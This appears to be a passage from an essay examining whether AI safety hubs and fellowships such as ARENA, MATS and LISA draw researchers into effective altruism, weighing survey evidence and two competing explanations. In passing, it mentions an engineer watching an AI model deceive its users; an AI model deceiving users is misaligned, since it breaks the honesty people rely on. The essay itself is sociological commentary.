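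By 2026, Constellation's *Network & Research* described the organisation's subject as technical and policy problems "from alignment and control to governance and risk communication". Part of the difference must reflect a real change, since the office has taken in many more organisations. But after FTX collapsed, any organisation with a history in EA had a reason to stop mentioning that history. Constellation could have changed how it describes itself faster than it changed who uses its office.

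### What the surveys ask

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked AI safety fellows or researchers whether they identify with effective altruism, or compared fellows' attachment to the movement before and after time in a hub.

ARENA's survey came closest to the right design. It asked all 29 participants in its January 2026 bootcamp about the same subjects before the first day and again on the last. Their average confidence in interpretability rose from 3.7 to 7.0 out of 10, and their confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them rose from 8.3 to 8.7. They rated the value of being at LISA at 9.9, and some said it was the first place where they hadn't felt alone in their interest in AI safety.

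None of ARENA's four measures of success concerns EA, and its summary of the results mentions EA only as one participant's line of work. The career figures are still useful, because people who arrive at 8.3 out of 10 have largely made up their minds about AI safety before they see the hub. LISA therefore can't have created most of their concern. The enthusiasm for LISA is harder to interpret. Someone who has finally found people who share her worries may be more open to their other opinions, or may just enjoy their company.

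ARENA could get a first answer by adding two questions to forms that everyone already fills in, one about the effective altruist label and one about the ideas. A group of 29 is small, but each person's answers could be compared with their own earlier ones. If six participants took up the label and none dropped it, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because with equal odds in each direction, all six changes would go the same way only about 3% of the time. Three changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time. Either result would combine the effects of the office, the course and the shared accommodation that ARENA books nearby.

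MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. The published analysis covers jobs, funding, publications and what people thought the programme had done for them, but not their involvement in effective altruism. Twenty-four respondents credited professional connections and 21 credited a reference from their mentor, which is evidence that they made contacts but doesn't show whether their beliefs changed. Because the survey took place after the programme, a question about effective altruism would have counted the alumni who were involved without showing when they had joined.

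The effective altruism movement's own survey can show how many effective altruists give priority to AI, but not what proportion of AI safety researchers are effective altruists. A fellow who has never joined the movement has little reason to fill it in. The 2024 edition had roughly 1,850 respondents, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*. Even if all of them cared about AI above all else, the proportion of AI safety researchers in the movement could be high or low.

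An older study, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, had a similar limit. The company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists separately in 2024. Because it sampled each group at only one time, the results can show how the groups differ, but not how many people move from one to the other.

Asking fellows only whether they identify with EA would also miss people who still hold its ideas but no longer use the label. In *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an effective altruist complains of a "tidal wave" of people who once identified with the movement and now describe themselves only as working on AI safety. If that is right, some hub regulars are moving away from the EA label, the opposite of what critics fear. A survey might show identification with EA falling during a fellowship even as fellows learned to reason like effective altruists.

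### Recruitment or a shared concern

Hubs can draw fellows into effective altruism without anyone intending it. A fellow who has just moved to Berkeley knows few people, and those who read her drafts and invite her to dinner are often effective altruists. One of them suggests she attend EA Global because several employers will be there. She meets a grantmaker, applies for money to continue her project, and learns to justify it by comparing it with other ways to prevent a catastrophe. Each step makes sense for her career. After a year, most of her friends are effective altruists, and their way of comparing causes seems like common sense to her.

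That account is plausible partly because it explains how a hub could influence fellows without mentioning EA in its advertising. LISA's conference events and the open EA presence at Mox fit it well. Nobody has shown how many fellows get past the early steps. The MIT team went to the conference and met the funders, but nothing in its report suggests that it joined anything.

Another reading is that the money and the familiar names at every hub reflect a shared concern about AI. Coefficient Giving supports AI safety because it wants to prevent catastrophes, and people who want the same thing apply to it. Accepting a grant doesn't make them effective altruists, just as a malaria researcher doesn't become a Quaker by taking money from a Quaker family's foundation. People can also come to worry about AI without effective altruism. A security official may do so by thinking about weapons, and an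 engineer by watching a model deceive its users. On this view, treating the funding and the names as signs of membership in a movement confuses the people who reached the problem early with everyone who works on it now.

The comparison works better for money than for daily life. If the malaria researcher ate ten meals a week with Quakers, her friends might reasonably wonder whether she would start going to Quaker meetings. Those who favour this reading also have to explain why some of the field's most useful conferences for job-seekers carry effective altruism's name. Their best answer is that effective altruists were organising such events when few others took AI safety seriously.

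Changes in what a fellow thinks about AI won't settle the question, because both readings predict them. A hub full of AI safety researchers should make people more worried about AI, or at least better informed, even if none of the researchers had heard of EA. Changes unrelated to AI would be better evidence. If the civil servant from Ottawa left Berkeley more afraid of an AI takeover, that would fit either reading. If she had also stopped giving to her father's hospice and started buying malaria nets, the people she ate lunch with might have influenced her, since her work on AI would not explain the change.
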